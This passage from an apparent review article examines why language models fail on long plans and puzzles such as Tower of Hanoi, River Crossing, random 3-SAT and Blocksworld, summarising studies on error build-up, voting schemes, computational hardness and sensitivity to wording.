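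The networks got worse as the chains got longer. In one design, the probability given to the correct entity fell from 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16. In the other, long inputs damaged the network's internal record of the current entity. When Liang and colleagues copied in the record from a run on a shorter input, accuracy on steps 12 to 19 rose from 5.5% to 83.6%. They found no lasting recovery after a first mistake. These networks have only three layers and do not write out their reasoning, so this is only a possible mechanism for large language models.

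In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) prove a bound that accounts for recovery from earlier errors. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *c* the greatest chance of recovering from a wrong intermediate result. If the model sees only what the current step requires, *e* stays fixed, and in the long run its result is wrong at least *e*/(*c* + *e*) of the time. With *e* at 0.1% and *c* at 1%, that is about 9%. If irrelevant text accumulates instead, in their analysis *e* climbs towards the error rate of random guessing, and the bound rises to about 99%. Large models do not deteriorate that badly in practice. If they did, GPT-5 would have been very unlikely to produce its correct 1,729-step plan for the lift domain.

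In direct inference, repair can only help in the chain of thought, before the model writes its final plan.

### Apple's four puzzles

These questions became a public dispute in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They chose Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocksworld because they could gradually enlarge each puzzle without changing its rules. A simulator checked every move so they could locate the first error. Any valid solution counted. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

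Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than standard models did, but the accuracy of all of them eventually fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this began at 7 or 8 disks, which takes roughly 100 to 200 moves. In Checker Jumping, it happened at 4 checkers a side, which takes 24 moves, and in River Crossing at 3 pairs, which takes 11. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left.

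The first mistake usually came early, within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves with 10 disks and at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt hardly changed the point of collapse. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Their data on first errors also rule out a constant error rate. A mistake about every 40 moves means *e* is about 2.5%, which would give a success rate of only 46% on 5 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 disks almost every time. It also got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Accumulated noise cannot explain that difference, since both answers are the same length at move 50. The model's shorter reasoning on very large puzzles may have played a part.

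### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen published his objections the same month, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the models ran out of room. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer holds the solution for roughly 12 disks. An earlier draft had put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, right where the collapse began, because it assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected this after commenters pointed out that they don't. He acknowledged that the collapse came well before the real limit and argued that the models were stopping before they had to. In one replication, a model had written that it would cut the list short to save space.

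His objection to River Crossing was more damaging. Shojaee and colleagues had kept the boat at three seats for all the larger puzzles, but no solution exists for six or more pairs with three seats. They had therefore marked models wrong on puzzles that could not be solved.

Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. He ran only a few trials. The program is a standard exercise a few lines long, so the result shows that the models knew the method. The test does not measure the separate ability to carry out that method by hand for hundreds of moves.

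In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They stood by their other results, because the models had gone wrong long before they ran out of tokens, and had failed at River Crossing with only three pairs. *BeyondBench*, a benchmark by Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), also suggests that token limits don't fully explain the failures. It leaves out problems whose answers would not fit, allowing about 12 tokens per Hanoi move (3,060 for 8 disks and 12,276 for 10), not counting the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged only 56% on its ten hardest tasks, which include Sudoku, graph colouring and Hanoi.

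In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling of tokens was to blame by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token. The model collapsed at 8 disks, while at the normal setting it still solved 18% of those puzzles. This rules out bad luck in sampling as the main cause, but the control is weaker than it looks because the most probable token can be wrong, so errors can accumulate at temperature zero too.

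The other control was an algorithm for Checker Jumping, meant to show that the failure to follow instructions was not limited to Hanoi. But this algorithm tries each possible move and backtracks at dead ends, so a model following it must still search for the solution. The Hanoi algorithm requires no search, so only the Hanoi test isolates the ability to carry out a known method.

### Solving the puzzles a few moves at a time

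Answer length does not seem to be the whole problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when it answered in short pieces. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked it for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. Over ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, it failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory of the moves did worse, struggling from 4 disks onwards. Most of their moves were legal, but they went back and forth without making progress.

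In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The prompt also included the full history of moves. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and none of those one-shot answers hit the 30,000-token limit. At 8 disks, when a model returned to a position it had already seen, it continued the way it had on an earlier visit about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

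These experiments removed the need for a long answer, and Su and colleagues also removed the need to track the disks. The models still had to choose the next move, which is hard in the middle of a Hanoi solution because the right move depends on which part of the stack is moving and where it is going. A model that lists all the moves at once can follow a familiar pattern from the beginning, and Su and colleagues suspect that memorised solutions helped the models in that case.

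Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. The hardest case was 5 pairs with three seats, followed by 4 pairs with three seats.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on a plan about eighteen times as long because the longer plan repeats one pattern. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With three seats, the ferrying pair has room for only one more person, so it would have to split up another pair. Eleven crossings are enough for 5 pairs, but they have to be exactly the right ones.

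It also had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle that had defeated the models in Apple's study. Lawsen was therefore right that the original River Crossing results were unsound, and the failure on small puzzles depended on the model. Apple's main Hanoi result held up for the models of 2025, which went wrong within a couple of hundred moves, with plenty of space left. But this does not establish a limit on reasoning, because a build-up of small execution errors produces much the same collapse.

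### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a team led by the Cognizant AI Lab solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). A program prompted the model for one move per call. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, and the model replied with a move and the resulting position.

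The program asked for several answers to each step and accepted the first one to get three votes ahead of every alternative. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being correct and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion, and a million decisions are all correct 99.9% of the time. At 99% accuracy per answer, a three-vote lead gives only a 34% chance of a perfect run, but a four-vote lead gives 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

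Voting works best when each call covers a single move. If a call covers ten moves, two correct answers have to match on all ten. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so Meyerson and colleagues had the program discard any answer over 750 tokens. It also discarded badly formatted answers instead of trying to fix them. Even with these checks, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

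The error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks. This is the best evidence that length caused much of the difficulty with Hanoi, since the model got through a million moves once the program kept each request short and used voting to correct occasional mistakes. However, the model was not solving the puzzle directly, because the program kept track of the position and counted the votes, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also used short requests, but with Apple's standard prompts, which give the rules and no method, and their model failed at about 8 disks.

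### Mistakes that voting cannot fix

Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, more votes make the result worse. Stopping at a three-vote lead gives the right answer 23% of the time, and waiting for a ten-vote lead gives it less than 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time, as Meyerson and colleagues had done. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step for up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Those steps differed from one model to another, so they are unlikely to be difficult in themselves.

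Their remedy, also called LEAD, asks the model to look eight moves ahead whenever its one-move answers disagree. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice. The program collects forecasts from the current position and the one before it, discards any that conflict with moves already made, and takes a vote on the current move. These are the success rates of GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping:

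| Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model almost always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers a side but never solved the shorter one with 15. Length cannot explain this. A model cannot solve a puzzle if the solution includes a position it consistently misreads, and a longer solution may happen to avoid all such positions. Failure still tends to become more likely as puzzles get larger, because longer solutions pass through more positions.

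LEAD also shows that requests can be too short. A model that sees only the current position cannot discover that its last move was a mistake. With o4-mini, looking ahead slightly reduced accuracy on the easy steps but improved it on the hardest ones, so the program looks ahead only when answers disagree.

### Giving the model less to read

The other way to reduce errors is to control what is in the model's context. Raju and Netrapalli did this within a single prompt by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them. This labeled each digit with its place, such as *x*³ for the thousands, which made the right digits easier to pick out. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

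Futuhi and Sturtevant built a planner on the same principle. Their structured context window is an external memory divided into blocks, each holding one instruction. A small transformer reads one block, writes any new instructions into other blocks and picks the block to read next. In Tower of Hanoi, the instruction to move five disks to the third peg becomes three new ones: move four disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and move the four disks onto it. Because the model reads only one block at a time, its input stays about the same size however long the plan gets.

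They trained the networks from scratch on such steps. On Blocksworld problems with 5 to 40 blocks, one network solved every test problem when the blocks started in a single tower, and 99.89% when they started in several. Another did equally well on the Pancake Puzzle, where the solver sorts a stack by flipping the top few pancakes.

When Futuhi and Sturtevant withheld 5% of the training steps, the network solved 92% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 15 disks, but with half the steps withheld it solved 41%. Most of the failures came from arithmetic on the block numbers, and they disappeared when a separate routine did the arithmetic. A version that stored the instructions in a stack, and so needed no block numbers, solved every puzzle with up to 20 disks.

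Short inputs alone were not enough. In another test, the network had to search a maze depth-first, following one path to its end before backing up to try another. It completed 449 of 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 778 times larger, completed none in the same setup and usually made a mistake at the first step. The small network had trained on exactly these steps, with mazes of the same sizes. Its success shows that a transformer can carry out a planning method reliably over long runs once it has learned the method. In this test, however, the researchers had chosen the method.

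### Short plans that fail and long plans that succeed

Length best explains failures in which every step is easy and the model already knows the rule. The clearest case is Tower of Hanoi with a supplied strategy, where accuracy falls as the number of moves grows and recovers when a program divides the work and checks it by voting. The Sokoban corridors, where the model mostly has to keep count, are probably similar. In such cases, better models should manage longer plans as their error rates fall, and they have. GPT-5 would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to have a 50% chance of writing a correct 1,729-step plan.

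The same explanation does not work for the 8-puzzle, where GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30% of the puzzles in one attempt. Even if every puzzle had needed the maximum of 31 moves, the model would have to make independent errors on almost 4% of moves to produce that result, roughly a hundred times the rate that fits the long lift plan. The 8-puzzle is harder because it has no pattern as simple as the lift plan's few repeated actions, and a move that looks like progress may have to be undone later. The three-seat River Crossing puzzles are hard in the same way, even though their solutions are short.

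Splitting a problem into steps also requires knowing what a good step is. Meyerson and colleagues could give their model a strategy because mathematicians solved the Tower of Hanoi long ago. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such simple steps. Sokoban may be one of them, since whether a push is safe can depend on where other boxes must go many moves later.

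## Are the problems that defeat models also the ones that are hard to compute?

Models that could write far longer plans for other problems failed on the 8-puzzle and the three-seat River Crossing. Both puzzles require a solver to weigh alternatives, and computer scientists have a detailed theory of how much work such problems take. If that theory also applied to language models, they would be less accurate on problems that take search programs longer to solve. Most tests of this idea use logic problems, because researchers can control precisely how hard these are for a search program.

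### NP-hardness and 3-SAT

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Seating a hundred wedding guests so that no enemies share a table may take a lot of trial and error, but you can check a finished plan by reading through the tables. Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. More exactly, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

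A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so small instances and many large ones can still be trivial.

The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each join three conditions with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true at once. Here is a formula with three variables and five clauses:

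1. *a* or *b* or *c*
2. not *a*, or *b*, or *c*
3. not *a*, or *b*, or not *c*
4. not *a*, or not *b*, or *c*
5. not *a*, or not *b*, or not *c*

Suppose a solver starts by making *a* true. This satisfies clause 1, but the other four clauses then depend on *b* and *c*. If *b* is true, clause 4 requires *c* to be true and clause 5 requires it to be false. If *b* is false, clauses 2 and 3 conflict in the same way. The solver has to go back and make *a* false, which satisfies clauses 2 to 5. Making *b* true then satisfies clause 1.

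Programs called SAT solvers work much like this. They guess a value, follow its consequences and back up when they reach a contradiction, or conflict. Modern solvers also record the cause of each conflict as a new clause, so they don't run into it again.

### Why the middle is hardest

Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight ways to set its three variables. The five clauses above leave three solutions, and the three missing ones would leave none. Researchers usually generate test formulas by picking clauses at random. With *n* variables and *m* clauses, the average number of solutions is

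2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ,

because there are 2ⁿ ways to set the variables and each has a 7/8 chance of satisfying any given clause. The average drops below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable, and beyond that point almost no large formula has a solution.

Solutions disappear sooner, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. At a ratio of 4.5, a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, yet nearly all such formulas have none. The average is high because a tiny minority have enormous numbers of solutions.

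Physicists predicted the figure of 4.267, and mathematicians proved much of the prediction only in 2026. According to Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, Carenini and then an OpenAI model proved that a fixed threshold exists for every clause size. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) proves that the 3-SAT threshold is no higher than 4.26678. The lower bound is much further from the predicted value, at 3.52, according to Vorobyev (2026) in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*.

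Formulas near this threshold are also the hardest for SAT solvers. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Chen and Chen ran the solver MiniSat on random formulas with 75 variables, and the number of guesses it needed peaked near 4.26. Below the threshold, solutions are plentiful and the solver soon finds one. Far above it, a wrong guess quickly leads to a conflict, which lets the solver rule out many possibilities at once. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, and the solver may make many more guesses before a wrong one causes a conflict.

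### Scores from early 2025

Two studies from spring 2025 looked for the same pattern in language models. Their scores are out of date because the models they tested are several generations old. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) used about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* They presented the formulas either as lists of numbers or as a menu puzzle, in which each guest likes some dishes, dislikes others and needs at least one of these preferences met.

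GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with few or very many clauses, but their accuracy fell to around 10% near the threshold. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better near the threshold than the others did on the easier formulas.

The four standard models, like a solver, had the most trouble with formulas of medium length, but guessing could explain this. They were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, where a guess is more likely to work. For an average formula with 10 variables, about 6% of random guesses succeed with 21 clauses and only 0.3% with 43, which is near the threshold. When a formula is much longer, a model can notice its length and answer that it has no solution. R1's accuracy did not depend on the number of solutions.

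R1's written reasoning also looked like search. R1 tried a value, followed the consequences and often returned to the guess that had caused a conflict. When it failed, it had usually stopped before trying every possibility, overlooked a clause or lost track of which variables it had unset. R1 was almost perfect on 2-SAT, a version with two conditions per clause that computers solve quickly.

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, tested nine models on 960 formulas with 4 to 15 variables. A quarter of the formulas had half the threshold number of clauses, a quarter had double, and the rest were at the threshold. Half of the threshold formulas had exactly one solution. OpenAI's o3-mini got 96.1% right overall, o1 88.9%, R1 81.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.9%. Even the reasoning models lost accuracy sharply on both threshold sets above 10 variables.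 The standard models did worse on formulas with too many clauses than on those with too few, probably because they often wrote out a solution when none existed.

NP-hardness cannot explain these failures, because the problems are too small for exponential growth to matter much. Ten variables have 1,024 possible assignments and 15 have 32,768, and an ordinary computer can try them all in under a second. The models probably fail because they have to carry out even a small search in text, without dropping a clause or forgetting which branch they are on.

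### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

Models can answer yes-or-no questions correctly by luck, and Zhang and colleagues found that luck accounted for much of their apparent skill. They gave 12 models random formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most models were almost always right at 3.5 and almost always wrong from 5.0 upwards. These models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy reflected how many of the formulas had a solution. Only GPT-5 gave this answer steadily less often as density increased, though the decline was later and more gradual than it should have been. Because yes-or-no answers can be lucky, the tests in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) also require a valid assignment whenever a model answers "satisfiable".

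Zhang and colleagues then built matched pairs of formulas by taking one with no solution and changing a single condition, or deleting one clause, to make it solvable. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets 50% of the formulas right but none of the pairs, while flipping a coin gets 25% of the pairs right.

The solvable formula in each pair is hard to solve by luck. Every solution must violate the original version of the changed clause, because otherwise it would also solve the original formula, which has no solution. All solutions therefore share the same values for three variables.

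With 25 variables, the models without reasoning training typically got fewer than 20% of the pairs right, worse than coin-flipping, even though their ordinary accuracy was about 50%. GPT-5 got 79%. With 50 variables it got 35%, but about four in five of its runs timed out, so the 35% is weak evidence.

Two variations on the test gave conflicting results. GPT-5 stayed highly consistent on pairs of 2-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables. The format was nearly the same and only the computation was easier, so this is the best evidence in these studies that computational hardness affects model performance. But Claude Opus 4 failed almost entirely on 2-SAT beyond 10 variables.

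The other variation translated the 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover problems, where the task is to decide whether a given number of points in a network is enough to touch every line. The translation is quick and exact, so the two versions are equivalent in complexity theory. GPT-5 still fell from 79% of pairs correct to about 27% at the size that corresponds to 25 variables. This may be partly because a translated problem is usually longer than the original formula.

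### Equal density, unequal work

Random formulas are a flawed test because the ones that are hardest for a solver also have a particular density, which a model can estimate from the text without doing any logic. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated solver difficulty from density by building formulas from networks.

Each line in the network is a variable, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of the lines touching it to be true. Every line touches two points, so the counts at all the points add up to an even number. Verma required an odd count at an odd number of points, which would make the total odd, so the formula is impossible to satisfy. If the network is a ladder, a solver can work along it rung by rung and find the contradiction with little computation. If the lines connect points at random, no such order exists, and the solver has to keep track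 of large parts of the network at once.

The two kinds of formula have almost the same density, but at about 60 variables the solver Glucose ran into 51 times as many conflicts on the random networks as on the ladders. The table gives the share of correct verdicts from three standard models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

| Formulas | Solver effort | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral 3 |
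|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, no solution | High | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder, no solution | Low | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Dense random clauses, no solution | Very low | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Sparse random clauses, solvable | Very low | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Two models did better on the ladders, and one did much better on the random networks. Pooled, the models were only 1.7 percentage points more accurate on the ladders, a difference that could easily be chance. They did worst, or nearly worst, on the dense random formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for the solver. The strongest pattern is again that the models tended to answer "satisfiable".

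Verma also checked whether a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote more on the formulas that take a solver more work. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it used a median of 8,385 on the random networks and 9,998 on the ladders. In a second run with a larger limit and larger formulas, the order reversed, but the difference was not significant. The model ran out of tokens on all 28 dense random formulas that it did not abstain from.

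The accuracy figures do not test the 51-fold contrast, because the verdicts cover only formulas with 12 to 30 variables. Glucose's conflict counts differed by a factor of about 3.5 at up to about 24 variables, and the gap reached a factor of ten only at around 36. The three models in the table are also not reasoning models, and their verdicts may reflect habit more than any attempt to solve the formulas.

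### Blocksworld problems that stopped the planners

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* describes the reverse case, in which a search program fails and a model succeeds. Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro four sets of Blocksworld problems that grow in different ways. The prompt contained the PDDL files, with the facts about the blocks in shuffled order, and one solved example. The researchers compared Gemini with LAMA and an optimal A* search, giving each planner 60 seconds per problem.

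| Problem set | What grows | LAMA solved | Gemini 3 Pro solved | Gemini's optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, with one block to fetch | 2 of 48 | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 10 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, number of towers and goal blocks together | 7 of 33 | 16 of 33 | 16 |

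The A* search solved almost no problems and failed on Harvest even with four goal blocks. LAMA solved no Harvest problem with more than 24 goal blocks, and its plans for those with 14 or more were longer than necessary. Gemini found optimal plans for problems with 49, 69, 84 and 104 goal blocks. Between those sizes, it failed on some problems and wrote needlessly long plans for others, and it solved none with more than 104.

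In Interleaved Harvest, the goal tower takes blocks from different towers in turn, so the order of digging matters. Here Gemini's plans were usually 25% to 35% longer than the shortest. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, but the results for individual problems come to 33% and 36%. Both show the share of optimal solutions falling from 21% to 10%. LAMA planned better on the smaller interleaved problems. With 10 towers, it found the shortest plan, which had 106 steps, while Gemini's had 132.

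### Two explanations for Gemini's success

One hypothesis is that Gemini simulates the procedure step by step in its reasoning. Summaries of that reasoning show it tracing which blocks sit above a target, listing them and then removing them in order. The length of the reasoning is also consistent with this hypothesis. Successful runs used about 47 tokens per step of the optimal plan, whether the plan was short or long, and failed runs tended to use the most tokens.

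The other hypothesis, geometric memory, is that a model might represent the blocks internally so that those in the same tower lie close together, which would let it find the right tower without scanning the whole shuffled list. The idea comes from experiments in which networks learned graphs during training, and nobody has shown that such representations form when the graph appears only in the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues favour step-by-step simulation and leave open whether geometric memory also helps, because testing it would require access to the model's internal activity.

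Some of the failed plans are also consistent with simulation. On the Grand Challenge, five of Gemini's 17 failed plans had exactly the optimal number of steps, including one with 1,284. In these cases the model probably had the right approach but made an illegal move along the way, as also happens in long Tower of Hanoi solutions.

### Sixty seconds and separate towers

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini bypasses the combinatorial explosion that stops the planners, but the planners' time limit weakens that comparison. At 47 tokens per step, Gemini's 766-step plan for 104 goal blocks used about 36,000 tokens of reasoning, which would take six minutes to generate at 100 tokens a second. When Corrêa and colleagues gave planners 30 minutes, Gemini 3 Pro still solved more Blocksworld tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, but only 35 to 29.

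The more serious problem is that most of these tasks require hardly any search. If no two goal blocks share a tower, the length of the shortest plan is

Σ 2 × depth(*b*) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1),

where the sum covers every goal block *b* and its depth is the number of blocks on top of it. In the smallest Grand Challenge problem, one goal block has seven blocks above it and the other has three. Moving ten blocks to the table takes 20 steps and stacking one goal block on the other takes two, which makes 22.

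A short program can write these plans by clearing one tower at a time. The deadlocks that make optimal Blocksworld planning NP-hard need two goal blocks in the same tower, so these problem sets don't contain them. Gemini uses a constant number of tokens per step, which is consistent with it writing the plans without search, since a search would also use tokens on options it later abandoned.

The planners failed for a different reason. Their input doesn't state that the towers are independent, so they can establish this only by searching through combinations. High Towers doesn't require this search, because the only thing to do is dig, but LAMA still failed with 12 towers of about 50 blocks each. Planners of this kind normally list every possible action before they start, and 600 blocks allow about 720,000 ways to stack or unstack a pair, so LAMA may have spent much of its minute making that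 list.

### Where the two kinds of difficulty meet

The problems that language models fail to solve only partly overlap with the ones that slow down search programs. This table sorts examples by how well models and search programs perform at the sizes researchers tested.

| | Models usually succeed | Models often fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Search programs are fast** | 2-SAT for the best reasoning models | 8-puzzle, random 3-SAT with 50 variables |
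| **Search programs struggle** | Spanner, Childsnack, small and medium Harvest problems | Large Sokoban levels |

A model that knows a simple method for a problem, or works it out from the rules, can ignore most of the combinations that slow down a search program. This is how Gemini could handle a hundred independent towers, and it fits the models' success on Childsnack.

Without a step-by-step method for solving a problem, a model has to try alternatives and remember which ones failed, as a search program does. The program makes millions of such steps without error, while a model can lose track within a few dozen. Computational hardness therefore matters for models mainly because it signals that no such method is available. It does not reliably predict how large a problem a model can solve, because models fail on random 3-SAT formulas and the 8-puzzle at sizes where an ordinary computer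 can check every possibility or position.

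## How much do models depend on problems resembling their training data?

Whether a model has a simple method for a puzzle may depend on its training data. If so, accuracy should fall when a problem looks unfamiliar, even if it is no harder, and when it is larger than any problem in the training data. The cleanest tests don't require knowing what commercial models were trained on. Some change only the wording of a problem, while others train a small model on easy problems and test it on harder ones.

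### Renaming Blocksworld a quarter at a time

Most tests of wording compare the usual names with meaningless ones. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, from October 2026, also tests mixtures of the two. The researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the names of actions and predicates (the words for facts, such as "on" and "clear") in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless strings, keeping the rules, goals and shortest plans the same. They gave the full PDDL files, without a worked example, to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model without reasoning training, and checked its plans with a validator.

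| Names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

Qwen attempted a plan every time. As the names disappeared, more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions whose preconditions did not hold. Every prompt included the full rules, so the model was probably relying on the names as well as the rules to work out what each action does.

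Each of the 40 problems counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the small rise at the end is probably noise. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last levels, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, barely overlap. Comparing results problem by problem would be a stronger test, since the same 40 problems appear at every level.

The choice of problems seems to matter at least as much as the names. In another test in the same study, Qwen solved only 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of 40 separately generated ones in Mystery wording. The renaming test may have used easier problems, because it included only those that a small breadth-first search had solved. In that pool, the median shortest plan has four steps and the longest has ten. In 15 of the pool's 126 problems, the goal is already met at the start.

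The experiment therefore shows that changing only the wording can make an older model fail on a large share of the very small problems it would otherwise solve. It doesn't show how renaming affects long plans or reasoning models. Newer models seem much less sensitive, since the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell by less than 6% when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names.

### A measure of difficulty that ignores names

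The same researchers looked for a way to estimate the length of a problem's shortest plan without solving it. The best was h_add, a classical planning heuristic that assumes actions never make any fact false. In the three-block problem, C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C. Under h_add's assumption, the hand still counts as empty after it picks something up. Lifting B and placing it on C takes two steps. Removing C from A, lifting A and placing it on B takes three. The heuristic adds these to get 5, while the real shortest plan has 6 steps.

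The researchers compared rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree perfectly. Across three domains, h_add's ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true plan lengths. Counting unmet goals gave 0.80, counting objects 0.66, and a neural network the researchers designed for the purpose 0.40. Qwen reached 0.83 after seeing 20 examples from other domains. It could identify fairly well which problems needed long plans, although it often could not write those plans. These results cover only problems with plans of up to 12 steps, because the researchers left out the ones their search could not solve.

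Plan length is a poor guide to where models fail. In Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, the median shortest plan has five steps, only one more than in Blocksworld. Yet Qwen and three smaller open models solved none of the 40 Logistics problems they were given.

### Two explanations for failure on larger problems

A model that solves small problems but fails on larger ones may have memorised associations between features of its training problems and their plans, or it may have learned a real procedure that works only on sizes like those in training. If it relies on memorised associations, changing a problem in ways that don't affect its solution should confuse it. Such changes should affect a model with a limited procedure less, and that model should also recover once the remaining work is small enough for the procedure to handle.

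A third possibility is that the model's procedure is general but has a small, constant chance of error at each step. We can calculate how accuracy would then decline and compare that with the results of four experiments that trained models on easy problems and tested them on harder ones.

- Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, which means they trained the existing model further. They used 4,000 problems with plans from each of eight planning domains, all in English.
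- Mannem and colleagues trained two small networks, T5-small and GPT-2, to write the next state of a puzzle, over and over, until they reached the goal.
- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, taught Qwen2.5-3B to solve a 2×2 Rubik's Cube. Tiny networks first learned the puzzle by trial and error, and Qwen learned from their solutions before practising with rewards.
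- Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, rewarded small models for correct answers to arithmetic word problems in which each step uses the result of the one before.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy on the harder problems if the error rate per step had stayed the same.

| Model and task | Trained on | Accuracy there | Harder test | Accuracy there | With a constant error rate |
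|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, eight planning domains | Plans of 3–16 steps | 99.3% | 17–32 steps | 34.8% | At least 93% |
| T5-small, Blocksworld | Sizes 1–7 | 97.3% | Sizes 8–10 | 81.0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Rubik's Cube | 3 turns | 90% | 5 turns | 45% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 1–5 steps | 90% at 5 steps | 10 steps | 60% | 81% |
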